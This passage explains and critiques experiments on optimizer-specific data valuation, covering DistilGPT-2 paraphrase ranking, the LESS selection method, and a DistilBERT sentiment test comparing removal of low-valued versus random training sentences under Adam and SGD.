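They repeated the paraphrase test with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model (82 million parameters), and about 1,000 training texts. When the validation text contained part of the original, the Adam formula gave the original an average rank of 3.4, while the SGD formula gave it 166.4. In the earlier study, the SGD formula had ranked such originals first among 320,000 texts. The two studies used different models, texts and training, but results that vary this much are a weak basis for royalties.

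### Fine-tuning language models

Choosing data is easier for fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset. A method called LESS already uses gradient products from a few saved versions of a model to select examples that teach it to follow instructions. LESS approximates the same score as first-order In-Run Data Shapley.

Ding and colleagues tested their values by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of 5,000 sentences. They removed some of the sentences, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on 872 others. The table shows averages over three runs.

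| Sentences removed | Adam: lowest-valued | Adam: random | SGD: lowest-valued | SGD: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 67.6% |

Removing the lowest-valued sentences was better than removing random ones in every case. With Adam, though, the advantage at 20% was only about three sentences out of 872, which could easily be chance.

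Ding and colleagues take the lower accuracy in the SGD columns as evidence that values must match the optimizer. But those models were also trained with SGD, which gave lower accuracy even when data was removed at random. Compared with random removal, the SGD values helped more. Testing the mismatch would require using SGD values to choose data for a model trained with Adam.
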